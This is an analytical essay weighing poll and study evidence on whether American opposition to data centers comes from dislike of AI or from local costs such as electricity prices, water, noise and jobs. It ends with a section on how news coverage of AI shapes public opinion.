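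Livestock causes far more warming today than data centers do, so current emissions can't explain that ranking. People may be thinking of how fast AI is growing. Or they may like meat and flights but dislike AI, and so more readily believe bad things about it. Their environmental complaints could then be sincere and still come partly from that dislike.

### What the Harvard study measured

Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, looked at which beliefs went together with support or opposition, rather than asking people for their reasons. For his survey in November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large facility nearby would affect pollution, the price of electricity, the local economy, lasting employment and quality of life. It also asked whether they would support or oppose each of four kinds of facility.

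Ansolabehere converted answers about support to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored .51, almost exactly neutral, compared with .61 for e-commerce warehouses, .57 for automobile factories and .37 for petrochemical facilities.

He then compared people with different beliefs about electricity prices. Those who thought a data center would lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than those who thought it would raise them. But people who expect higher prices may also expect more pollution and fewer jobs, so some of the gap may come from those other worries. He therefore put all five beliefs into one statistical model, which in effect compares people who disagree about prices but share the other four beliefs. The estimated gap fell by about half, to roughly 18 points.

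Perceived quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other belief, according to the Salata Institute. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) gives a smaller gap, with quality of life mattering twice as much as electricity prices.

Gallup's March survey also suggests that energy costs matter less than people assume. Among adults who worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73% opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of those who didn't worry. The gap was much larger for the environment, with 78% of those who worried about it opposed, compared with 52% of those who didn't.

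There is good reason not to read too much into Ansolabehere's result, though, because "quality of life" is so broad that saying a data center would harm it is close to saying that one doesn't want it. A man who opposes the project because he hates AI might well say it would make his town a worse place to live, and his opposition would then count in the model as an effect of quality of life. The survey didn't ask about attitudes to AI, so there is no way to distinguish him in the data from a neighbor who is worried about trucks.

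The model may also understate the importance of bills. If a woman thinks higher electricity prices will make her town a worse place to live, her worry about prices affects her view partly through quality of life, and the model doesn't count that part as an effect of prices. The 36-point gap is also a rough figure, because only 8% of respondents, about 80 people, expected a data center to lower prices.

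The study also predates the 2026 swing against data centers. About 40% of Ansolabehere's respondents supported a local data center and 32% opposed one, but by the summer of 2026 most pollsters no longer found more support than opposition. In the study, 66% already expected a data center to raise electricity prices, so expecting higher bills was evidently not enough to turn most people against data centers in 2025. Something else must have changed since then, or people must have started to mind the bills more.

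In Pew's figures, opinion worsened between January and August on all five effects that Kennedy tracks, and most on quality of life nearby. The share who said data centers were mostly bad for local jobs rose from 15% to 24%, and for local tax revenue from 12% to 21%. In January, more people had thought data centers were good for each of these than bad.

Few people can have checked their county's tax receipts in between. A general dislike of data centers probably influenced people's answers on every topic, as the affect heuristic would predict. Some of the change could also have come from news about tax breaks, which several states were reconsidering.

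### Electricity bills

A data center can lower its neighbors' electricity bills or raise them, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year for its plants and lines and sells 6 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so it must charge 10 cents per kWh to cover them. If a data center buys another 1.5 billion kWh and the existing equipment can supply it, the same $600 million is spread over 7.5 billion kWh, and the charge falls to 8 cents. But if the utility has to spend an extra $250 million a year on new equipment, the charge rises to 11.3 cents.

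For most of the past decade, the first case seems to have been the usual one. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that every 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%. By that estimate, the growth between 2019 and 2024 would have cut the average customer's rates by about 6%. In Virginia, where data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity, prices rose by close to the national average.

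Developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centers seem to hold prices down even if they didn't. To account for this, Watten and colleagues used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan assigned to each state. That length is a fairly weak predictor of where data centers went, but they argue that it has no other connection with electricity prices after controlling for a state's population and economy. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund. Watten and colleagues also warn that the effect on prices could reverse if supply can't keep up.

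In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) compared changes across counties since 1995 and came to the opposite conclusion, that data center growth raised local electricity prices, along with house prices and employment. They also needed something that predicts where data centers go, and used closeness to long-distance fiber-optic cables and the size of a county's urban, college-educated population in 1980. But cities with many graduates have prospered since 1980 for many reasons, and that prosperity could have raised house prices and perhaps electricity prices, so I would not give this study more weight than the other.

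The evidence that data centers are raising costs is much stronger for the last couple of years, at least in PJM, the grid that serves 65 million people in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in future years. Data centers were responsible for $29.4 billion (46%) of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Some of those data centers don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand.

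These charges came to $10.48 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, according to the grid's independent monitor (Utility Dive, 2026). That is about one cent per kWh, or $10 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh, if its utility passes on the full amount. The total wholesale price rose by $37 per megawatt-hour in a year. The $10.48 excludes any effect data centers had on the price of the energy itself. Unless that effect was large, most of the increase had other causes.

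Texas may see a similar increase. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled the effect of completing 371 announced projects in the state by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kWh, or about $16 a month for the same household. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and one-third from transmission charges. Building new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Companies could therefore prevent much of the increase by adding new generation as well as paying for their own power lines, but paying for the lines alone would leave most of it in place.

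Opponents thus have good reason to worry that data centers will raise their bills over the next few years, and in PJM this has already happened to some extent. But data centers explain less of the rise in electricity prices since 2020 than opponents claim. Nationally, rates rose slightly more slowly than other consumer prices between 2021 and 2024, and California's steep increases were largely due to wildfires. An extra cent or two per kWh also can't double a bill, which is what the man in Oneonta, New York, believed data centers had done to his.

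People can pay for data centers far from where they live. Lapp (2026), who represents Maryland's utility customers, complains that they must pay $2 billion toward PJM transmission projects built overwhelmingly for data centers, even though their own area has little or no data center demand. Some people who oppose data centers therefore have a financial reason to do so even when none are nearby, though commentators tend to conclude that such opponents' motive must be AI.

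### Water, noise and pollution

Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University whom Ramakrishnan and Sanders consulted, calls data centers' use of water for cooling "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". If each resident uses 100 gallons a day, a data center that draws 500,000 gallons a day, the threshold in the Grove City ballot measure, would add half a percent to the water demand of a city of a million people but double that of a town of 5,000.

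National figures therefore can't rule out problems in a particular town. Small towns may face such problems more often, because 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas but developers plan most new ones for rural areas. In their study of counties, Alvarez and colleagues found lasting increases in withdrawals from public water supplies.

Clark and colleagues think misleading early reporting may have exaggerated the concern about water. They also say that Amazon and Google each lost a high-profile project because of water use. Both could be true. The belief that data centers are draining the country's water is wrong, but the effect on a particular town depends on how the building will be cooled, where the water will come from and how much the town has to spare.

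Noise depends even more on the site. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Hicks mentions preliminary research in Northern Virginia that found higher noise levels around data centers. Only 5% of the people Clark and colleagues surveyed chose noise as their main concern, but most Americans don't live within earshot of a data center. For the few who do, noise could easily be the worst thing about living there. Air pollution also varies. Some operators have turned to gas turbines on site, which tend to make the local air worse, while others take all their power from the grid.

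### Jobs and taxes

More than half of the supporters in Gallup's survey said they wanted a data center for the jobs. The jobs argument is probably the weakest of the common arguments on either side. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places that got a large data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. This comparison is sensible because places that attract data centers were already growing faster than others. Over the first decade, a typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs, and wages didn't change.

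In Texas, Hicks found no statistically significant net gain in information jobs. Hiring in data processing went up, but other parts of the information sector seem to have shrunk by a similar amount. He did find about 195 extra jobs in commercial construction for each data center that opened, which is consistent with temporary work.

Larger claims about jobs often come from input-output models. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that these start with the jobs at the data center, then add jobs at suppliers and in shops where the workers spend their pay. Hicks objects that the models count every new job as a gain for the region, even if the person who fills it has left another job nearby.

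Opponents are right when they say that a data center brings few permanent jobs, but those who say it will destroy local jobs have little evidence, unless they mean that the AI it runs will do so.

A data center's effect on public finances depends on the deal. A large campus can become one of a county's biggest taxpayers, but Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centers cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, so a county can gain money even when the state loses it. According to Brookings, companies like Amazon and Google choose sites mainly for power, land and fiber, so some of these tax breaks may subsidize data centers they would have built anyway.

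Home prices rose by 2% to 5% in places that got a large data center. This is evidence against the fear that a data center lowers property values across a whole area. Houses right next to one could still lose value, however, and renters don't benefit from higher home prices.

### What would change people's minds

An experiment in Germany avoids some of the problems with asking people for their reasons. In *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, Heering and Voeten (2025) had participants evaluate hypothetical data centers whose features varied at random, including the energy source, the effect on electricity prices and the operator's nationality. Participants' answers can show what matters to them even if they couldn't have named it.

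Energy, price and local effects all changed support for data centers, but ownership stood out. Germans strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and this effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. Yet reminding people about digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own computing and data, only slightly raised support for building more data centers.

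The owner's nationality doesn't affect the noise or the water table, so people clearly judge data centers on more than local costs. The result fits better with a concern about who is in control than with a judgment about AI, since a German company could run the same models. It may not carry over to the United States, where most of the big operators are domestic.

Clean energy also seems to matter to Americans. In two 2026 polls for Climate Power, supporters of data centers outnumbered opponents once the question specified clean energy, by 25 points in the earlier poll. Clean energy doesn't make AI itself less threatening, so if the polls are right, many voters' objections are at least partly about the power supply. But mentioning a benefit and no drawbacks in a question tends to increase support.

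The University of Virginia team asked people who didn't support a local data center what size of one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which on the Texas estimate would cover about 50 years of higher electricity bills. So either bills are a small part of what bothers people, or they were bargaining. Another 22% would accept only a rebate of more than $1 million, and most of them presumably meant no. Some may object to AI on principle, and others may be attached to the place where they live.

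### Why stated reasons can't settle the matter

People often don't know what caused their own opinions. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.

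An opponent of a data center could make the same kind of mistake and name water because she has heard a lot about it. But the shoppers couldn't have found a good reason for their choice, because the stockings were identical. Someone kept awake by cooling fans is in a much better position to say what bothers him.

The opponents who told the Virginia researchers that AI development had influenced them were also guessing at the causes of their own opinion. Their answers are therefore no better evidence for the first link than mentions of water are against it.

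Public hearings add a different problem, because residents have an incentive to raise complaints that a planning board can act on. Those who hear their neighbors talk about wells may also come to believe those arguments. On Reddit, where no zoning rules apply, Koyama and colleagues found that emotional or provocative political posts attracted the most engagement, while concerns about water and power were scattered across threads with less engagement. This is consistent with people feeling most strongly about something other than water and power, but political posts get more attention on almost any subject.

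If opponents have a motive they aren't mentioning, it could be quality of life rather than AI. Ansolabehere told Axios that quality of life "doesn't often get voiced very clearly" in public debate. Someone who wants the field across the road left undeveloped may feel that this sounds selfish and talk about the aquifer instead.

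## Tests of whether opposition to data centers is really about AI

Polls can test the first link without relying on the reasons opponents give, but headline writers have drawn opposite conclusions from them. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026), which reports on Masley's review of the polls, and Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* both reject the AI explanation. Cole's *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (2026), which discusses an experiment at the University of Virginia, takes the other side. Masley's conclusion, as TechSpot describes it, is milder than TechSpot's headline. He thinks the main causes are "not simply" skepticism about AI or distrust of Big Tech.

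### Changing what the data center is for

In their August 2026 poll, Public First and ITIF asked 2,007 adults whether they would support building more of four things in America. ITIF gives these results:

| | Support | Oppose | Net support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% | +18 |
| Data centers for storing government data | 37% | 26% | +11 |
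| Office space for a new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% | +5 |
| Data centers for training AI models | 31% | 33% | −2 |

Net support for data centers is 20 points lower when their purpose is training AI than when it is banking and streaming. ITIF says a majority supports data centers for banking and streaming, but the share is 42%, which is less than a majority.

The AI laboratory was less popular than a data center for banking, even though an office full of programmers doesn't deplete groundwater or make noise all night. If people objected to the buildings and not the AI, we would expect the reverse, because when the same pollsters asked about projects in people's own communities, an office complex had net support of +10 and a data center −20. So some people seem to oppose a project because it involves AI, even when it has none of a data center's local drawbacks.

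But the effect is too small to make AI the main reason for opposition. If the two kinds of data center differ only in purpose, AI accounts for nine of the 33 percentage points of opposition to those that train models, or just over a quarter. The other 24% of respondents would also object to a data center that stored personal photos.

Even a quarter may overstate AI's role. The pollsters replaced AI with services that people use every day, so some of the difference may come from liking those services. Opposition was only seven points higher for AI than for storing government data. People may also have pictured a bigger building when the question mentioned AI. But a quarter is too low if many people assume that any new data center will serve AI, even when a pollster gives another purpose.

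Location matters about as much as purpose. Net support was −2 for AI data centers somewhere in America but −20 for a data center of unstated purpose in people's own community. Even if everyone assumed that the local one would train AI, its being nearby lowered net support by another 18 points. Fear of AI doesn't explain that difference, since a model trained in the next state would be just as dangerous.

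A data center's purpose matters more to Democrats than to Republicans. Among people planning to vote Democratic in the midterms, net support was +14 for banking data centers and −12 for AI data centers. Among those planning to vote Republican, it was +35 and +22 respectively. The parties were 34 points apart on AI data centers and 21 points apart on banking ones, so most of the partisan gap does not depend on AI being the purpose.

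ITIF does not say whether each respondent rated all four projects or just one chosen at random. If they rated all four, the contrast may have encouraged them to rate AI lower, or they may have tried to be consistent and given similar answers, which would hide part of the effect. Either possibility would make the result weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

Another poll seems to show a much larger effect, largely because it has been misread. In February 2026 the pollster Echelon Insights asked 1,002 registered voters whether they would support a data center in their community, and then whether knowing that it would train AI would make them more or less likely to support it. In *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, Davis compares the 49% of Republicans who supported a data center with 24% described as supporting an AI one. But the second question asked how their support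 would change, not whether they would support an AI data center.

But the 24% must be the share who became more likely to support it. A Republican who likes data centers and doesn't care what they are for would count toward the first figure but not the second. The fair comparison is with Echelon's parallel question about a data center for online searches and streaming, but Davis doesn't give its results.

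### Comparing data centers with other buildings

Researchers at the University of Virginia ran a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. According to the National Security Institute, they conclude that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three, but when asked about a data center, they judge the AI industry instead. Cole reports that people opposed data centers even more than nuclear plants, and attributes the opposition to data centers to distrust of developers, Big Tech and the federal government rather than to worry about living nearby.

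The first result is credible because the researchers randomly assigned which facility each person read about, and Jones reports the same ranking from Gallup. But the ranking doesn't show why people like one facility less than another. The researchers couldn't randomly assign distrust of Big Tech, so any link between that distrust and opposition to data centers may not be causal.

Even if AI didn't exist, distrust of technology companies would tend to predict opposition to data centers better than opposition to landfills, because technology companies build data centers but not landfills. A resident may distrust a developer because he expects it to break its promises about noise, in which case his opposition is about a building near his house, not AI.

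Another of the experiment's findings is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion. People expected a data center to bring few local jobs or benefits, unlike a warehouse. That is a judgment about pros and cons, mostly correct about permanent jobs, and it would make warehouses more popular even if nobody had heard of AI. The Salata Institute reports that data centers also scored below warehouses in the Harvard study of November 2025, months before the big swing in opinion.

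To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers would need to add a data center of the same size that is used for something other than AI. They would also need to word their questions carefully. The University of Virginia's June survey question named AI, and if the experiment did the same, the wording itself could have led people to think about the AI industry.

### Offering rules on AI

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute came close to testing whether rules on AI would soften the opposition. It asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels to choose between pairs of policies. These are the results in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026):

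| Options offered | No new data centers here | Data centers, no AI-specific rules | Data centers, with guardrails on AI | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ban or no rules | 57% | 21% | not offered | 22% |
| A ban or guardrails | 38% | not offered | 47% | 15% |
| No rules or guardrails | not offered | 6% | 73% | 20% |

The main finding of the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) is that opposition fell from 57% to 38%. The ban was worded the same way both times, and only the alternative to it changed.

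In the first pair, the alternative to the ban specified that users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and that companies producing AI would face no additional regulation. A voter who has nothing against data centers but opposes that policy could choose the ban to reject it. So the 57% may overstate opposition to an ordinary data center, which would exaggerate the drop. The respondents had also just answered 22 questions about AI, several of which mentioned bioweapons, so they already had AI in mind.

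The guardrails could include job protections such as retraining, as well as safety requirements and transparency rules, so a voter who switched might have wanted any of these.

The institute's publicity also overstates support for the guardrails. It reports majority support for a local data center with guardrails, but the figure was 47%. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) adds that 72% of Democrats would accept a local data center with guardrails, but the only alternative in that pairing was a data center without rules. When the alternative was a ban, Democrats split 44% to 44%.

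Even taken at face value, the drop amounts to only a third of the voters who first chose the ban. The others may object to the building itself, or they may object to AI and doubt that the guardrails would work. The drop was nearly the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents, at 18 to 20 points.

The poll did not include a concession unrelated to AI. If a promise to pay for new power lines also cut support for a ban by 19 points, the poll's result would show only that people like concessions. Davis gives some reason to expect this, reporting that in nearly every group, half or more of Echelon's respondents reacted well to developers who promised, for example, to cover their full electricity costs.

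### Where opponents live

Among opponents of data centers, 8% know of one near their home, the same share as among Americans as a whole, according to Milltown Partners figures reported by Bove.

In Milltown's poll, 34% of voters opposed a data center near their home. If the two 8% figures are comparable, opposition among the people who know of one is

0.08 × 34% ÷ 0.08 = 34%,

the same as among everyone else. Pew likewise found that living near a data center has little effect on what people think of them.

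The finding that 92% of opponents don't know of a data center nearby counts against the idea that noise and fumes from existing data centers drive national opinion. It counts less against explanations based on what people expect, because someone fighting a proposed data center on their road probably has none nearby yet and would be among the 92%. Pew partly addressed this by counting planned data centers as well as existing ones, but many people won't know what developers have planned. Neither result shows that opponents who live far from data centers are objecting to AI.

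Milltown also found that attitudes to AI and large technology companies were a better indicator of opposition than living near a data center, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects*. But if living near a data center predicts almost nothing, almost any attitude will predict opposition better. Milltown also groups unease about AI with distrust of Big Tech and worry about economic fairness, and a person could have either of the last two without minding AI.

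Public First's polling offers a better comparison. People who believe AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers than others are. They are also more negative about other kinds of development, but the gap is far wider for data centers, so a general tendency to dislike whatever pollsters ask about can't fully explain it.

But it doesn't settle whether one attitude causes the other. When Public First made people choose between considerations, those inclined to oppose a data center cared most about resources. When people chose among hypothetical data centers, water use mattered most, ahead of permanent jobs. These choices fit poorly with the idea that AI is the main objection.

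### Groups that are wary of both

The June 2026 poll of Texas voters shows the two attitudes lining up across groups. These figures are from Henson:

| | Oppose a data center in their community | Expect AI to hurt the economy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rural | 62% | 55% |
| Suburban | 60% | 54% |
| Urban | 45% | 36% |
| Democrats | 71% | 61% |
| Independents | 62% | 47% |
| Republicans | 44% | 40% |

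Henson thinks skepticism about AI is likely adding to the opposition, and points out that Texans objected much less to earlier data centers, which served cloud computing. This is some evidence for that view, but the earlier data centers were also often smaller, which could help explain the difference.

Similar levels of opposition to data centers and pessimism about AI don't show that the same people hold both views. Among rural Texans, the share who both oppose a data center and expect AI to hurt the economy could be anywhere from 17% to 55%. If the two views were unrelated, the share would be about 34%. Henson acknowledges that the pollsters didn't ask opponents for their reasons.

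In the poll, about 60% of both urban and rural Texans had heard a lot about AI, but 49% of rural Texans had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 36% of urban ones. This suggests a local cause. Rural Texans may have turned against data centers before they turned against AI.

Whether groups that are more negative about AI are also more opposed to data centers also depends on which groups one compares. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to be negative about AI's impact on the country (47% vs. 30%) and to oppose a local data center (70% vs. 57%). The same pattern did not hold by party. Independents were the most negative about AI, at 46%, but only 53% of them opposed a data center. Among Democrats, 41% were negative about AI and 69% opposed a data center. The survey included only 157 independents, so their figures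 are rough.

### What the four-month change rules out

Annenberg's contrast between the two trends is the best-known evidence against the first link, so it is worth checking how firm it is. A standard error is the typical size of the error that chance produces in an estimate. If we treat Annenberg's two surveys as independent samples, the standard error of the change in opposition is

√(1.68 × 0.489 × 0.511 / 1,330 + 1.67 × 0.606 × 0.394 / 1,320) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

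The first number in each half is the design effect, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center gives as 1.68 for the spring survey. The rise of 12 points is nearly five standard errors. If opinion hadn't changed, chance would produce a difference that large only a few times in a million. The standard error for views of AI is also about 2.5 points, so the fall from 42% to 39% is about one standard error. Chance would produce a change at least that large roughly one time in three.

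Treating the spring and summer samples as independent is too cautious, because 93% of the spring respondents answered again in the summer. When the researchers followed those individuals, they estimated that opposition to data centers rose by 12.5 points (range 9.0 to 16.1), while negative views of AI fell by 1.4 points (range from a 5.1-point fall to a 2.3-point rise). Even if negative views rose by 2.3 points and every additional AI pessimist became an opponent of data centers, growing dislike of AI would explain less than a fifth of the increase in opposition.

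This is strong evidence against the claim that people turned against data centers because their views of AI were getting worse. It is not strong evidence against the first link, since people who already disliked AI may have come to connect it with data centers.

Suppose that 40% of adults disliked AI in both surveys, and that in the spring 55% of them opposed a local data center, along with 45% of everyone else. Total opposition was then 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 45 = 49%. Opposition could have reached 61% in at least two ways:

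| | Opposed, among people who dislike AI | Opposed, among everyone else | Opposed, all adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring | 55% | 45% | 49% |
| Summer, if only people who dislike AI changed | 85% | 45% | 61% |
| Summer, if both groups changed equally | 67% | 57% | 61% |

If opposition to data centers rose only among people who disliked AI, that would strongly suggest that dislike of AI contributed to the increase. If it rose equally among everyone else, dislike of AI had nothing to do with the increase. The averages are the same in both cases, so the headline figures cannot show which happened.

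Researchers need to cross-tabulate each survey, comparing opposition to data centers among respondents with different views of AI. Annenberg's published tables divide respondents by party, age and AI use, but not by their view of AI. Even if opposition were much higher among AI's critics, at 85% for example, that would not prove that AI was the cause. Young people dislike AI more than older people do, and they may also have seen more campaigning against data centers. Researchers would have to compare people of the same age and party who hold different views of AI.

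In the summer, 60.6% of adults opposed a data center in their area and 39.5% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. At least 21% of adults, more than a third of all opponents, must therefore have opposed a data center without expecting AI to be bad for the country. For the spring, the same calculation gives a minimum of only a seventh of opponents.

People may be uneasy about AI without expecting it to harm the country overall. Annenberg's respondents were much gloomier about some areas of life than about the country as a whole. In the summer, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security, and 58% expected it to harm jobs. Every opponent of data centers could be worried about what AI will do to privacy, but a worry that common can't do much to explain why some people oppose data centers and others don't.

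### People who use AI a lot

Annenberg's comparison of people who use AI with people who don't gives some idea of which case is closer to the truth. Heavy users are those who used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month. The figures are from the summer survey, except those on utility costs, which are from the spring.

| | Nonusers | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
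| Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| Expect AI to harm jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect AI to harm privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Expect AI to raise or otherwise worsen household utility costs | 34% | 39% | 38% |

Heavy AI users are far less negative than nonusers about what AI will do to the country, yet they oppose data centers almost as much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that people's AI use in the spring did not predict their later opposition to data centers. If dislike of AI were the main cause of opposition, we would expect a bigger gap between heavy users and nonusers.

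If AI use affects opposition only through people's view of AI, the two hypothetical cases imply different gaps in opposition between nonusers and heavy users. If 85% of AI's critics and 45% of everyone else were opposed, opposition should be about 67% among nonusers and 57% among heavy users, a gap of ten points. If 67% of critics and 57% of everyone else were opposed, the gap should be between two and three points. The actual gap was four points, with a margin of error of between nine and ten. This is closer to the second case, in which AI doesn't matter much, but it doesn't rule out the first.

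The increases suggest something similar. Opposition rose by 11 points among nonusers and 12 among heavy users. If only AI's critics had changed their minds, it should have risen by about 16 points among nonusers and nine among heavy users. These groups are small, and some people moved between them, so this is only weak evidence.

The result could also be consistent with the first link because heavy users are just as worried as nonusers about jobs and privacy. If those worries lead people to oppose data centers, using AI would make little difference to their opposition. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the surveys, observes that heavy users' optimism disappears when they are asked about privacy, jobs or a nearby data center. But opposition would also be similar across levels of AI use if people simply disliked the prospect of a large industrial building.

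*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a California Institute of Technology survey of 2,247 registered voters, whom YouGov interviewed in December 2025. High and moderate users of AI were 20% more supportive of a local data center than other people. The most likely reason this differs from Annenberg's result is the wording. The Caltech respondents had just read about a data center "used for training AI", while Annenberg's question didn't mention AI. People's feelings about AI may affect their answers mainly when a pollster brings AI up.

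Clark and Halsey randomized part of their text, but not the part about AI. All respondents read how much water and electricity a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used in a month. A third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, and another third read comparisons for the electricity. The comparisons made little difference, and more than 60% of each group were opposed. Respondents evidently weren't making careful calculations about water, but the large numbers they all saw could still have alarmed them.

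### What each kind of test can establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vary the purpose at random | Naming AI changes people's answers | Whether they had AI in mind before anyone named it |
| Vary the type of building at random | Data centers are less welcome than other buildings | Which difference between the buildings matters |
| Vary the rules on offer | Some opponents would accept a deal that includes rules on AI | Whether cheaper electricity would win them over too |
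| Compare people or groups once | Dislike of AI and opposition to data centers go together | Which came first, and whether something else caused both |
| Repeat the same survey | Opposition rose while views of AI stayed flat | Whether the new opponents already disliked AI |

A stronger test would combine several of these. Researchers could survey people's views of AI, then wait a few months so that those questions don't influence later answers. They could then describe a data center of fixed size and water use to the same people, randomly varying whether it serves AI and whether the developer guarantees their electricity rates. If AI is the main objection, changing the purpose should matter more than the guarantee, especially to people who disliked AI at the start. In the meantime, Annenberg could publish its data-center results broken down by respondents' views of AI, since it already has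 both answers from 1,241 people.

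## How news coverage frames AI and whether it changes opinion

Few Americans have been inside a data center or watched anyone train an AI model, so much of what they believe about either must come from the news, social media and other people. News coverage could therefore cause attitudes that look like reactions to AI itself or to local costs. It could also lead people to associate AI with data centers.

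Media researchers distinguish several ways coverage might change opinion. One is agenda setting, in which the news affects which topics people think about. If newspapers run a story a day about AI and jobs and one a year about AI and farming, readers will tend to regard jobs as the more important issue. The theory predicts that people will worry most about the risks the news covers most, but it doesn't predict whether they will end up for or against AI.

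Framing affects how people judge a topic once they are thinking about it. A report on a hospital's diagnostic software can open with a tumor the software found and doctors would have missed, or with a sick patient who was sent home because of the software. If such framing changes opinion of AI, people who happen to read the second version should think worse of it than those who read the first, and changes in how journalists frame AI should come before changes in opinion.

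Cultivation is a slower effect. Research on television in the 1970s proposed that people who watched a lot of it came to see the world as more violent than it is. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who see many stories about dangerous machines will view AI differently from those who see few, and that opinion will change over years. This makes it hard to use cultivation to explain a jump in concern over eight months, like the one in 2023.

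Much AI news falls into two frames. The "social progress" frame presents AI as a way to improve people's lives. The "Pandora's box" frame, also known as "Frankenstein's monster", presents it as something people can't control once they release it. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis, found that these were the most common frames in three major newspapers and a cable news network, and that most of the stories were positive.

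### How the tone of AI news has changed

Optimistic news articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over 30 years, according to *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Both kinds became much more common after 2009.

*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) analyzed 14,752 articles from 14 American news outlets and magazines, using software that scores a text by its positive and negative words. The articles' tone became slightly more negative between 2018 and 2024, but their language about the future increasingly favored opportunities over dangers, especially in centrist outlets.

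Both results can be right, because an article might describe a lawsuit against an AI company in gloomy terms and then quote an investor who expects the technology to transform medicine. Word counts are a crude measure, though, because even a positive article about AI that detects cancer will contain many negative words. Paluch also searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so the study misses articles that mention only ChatGPT.

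Worldwide, the shift toward negative coverage was much faster in 2026. CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for public relations clients, evaluated 6,006 articles that 500 leading outlets published between January and June. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports that 28% of the coverage was negative, up from 13% in 2025, and 47% was positive, down from 57%.

North American coverage of AI is gloomier than coverage elsewhere, but so is North American news in general. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied 8,924 articles about AI from English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, along with 4,000 articles from the same regions that were mainly about something else. They used AI models to rate the tone:

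| Share of articles that were negative | North America | Other regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles about AI | 33% | 13–15% |
| Other articles | 41% | 15–25% |

In North America, news coverage of AI was more positive than coverage of other subjects. Americans may be more pessimistic about AI than Indians partly because they read more bad news about everything. But few people in China or the Middle East rely on English-language newspapers, so the comparison is weak evidence of what most people there read.

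North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson. The gap fell to five points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much, since a model can rate an article as negative because it warns about AI.

Americans have noticed the change in tone. Ipsos found that 38% describe the AI news they see as mostly favorable, down from 44% a year earlier, and 79% say they see more AI coverage than six months before. These figures measure people's impressions of the news, and someone who has turned against AI may notice negative stories more.

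### Whether people worry about what the news covers

CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries about the risks of AI. This makes a simple test of agenda setting possible, because Sanchis gives figures for the same eight risks in the news and in the survey:

| Risk | Share of coverage of these risks | Share of people who call it serious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job losses | 20% | 45% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 46% |
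| Cybercrime and fraud | 18% | 51% |
| Loss of privacy | 15% | 43% |
| AI beyond human oversight | 13% | 40% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% | 36% |
| Bias and discrimination | 5% | 20% |
| Help with making dangerous materials | 1% | 22% |

The two rankings are almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Agenda setting would produce this pattern, but journalists may instead be writing about what already worries their readers, or both groups may be reacting to the same events, such as a wave of AI-assisted fraud. The amounts of coverage and concern match less closely than the rankings. Dangerous materials got a twentieth as much coverage as job losses, yet about half as many people call them a serious risk.

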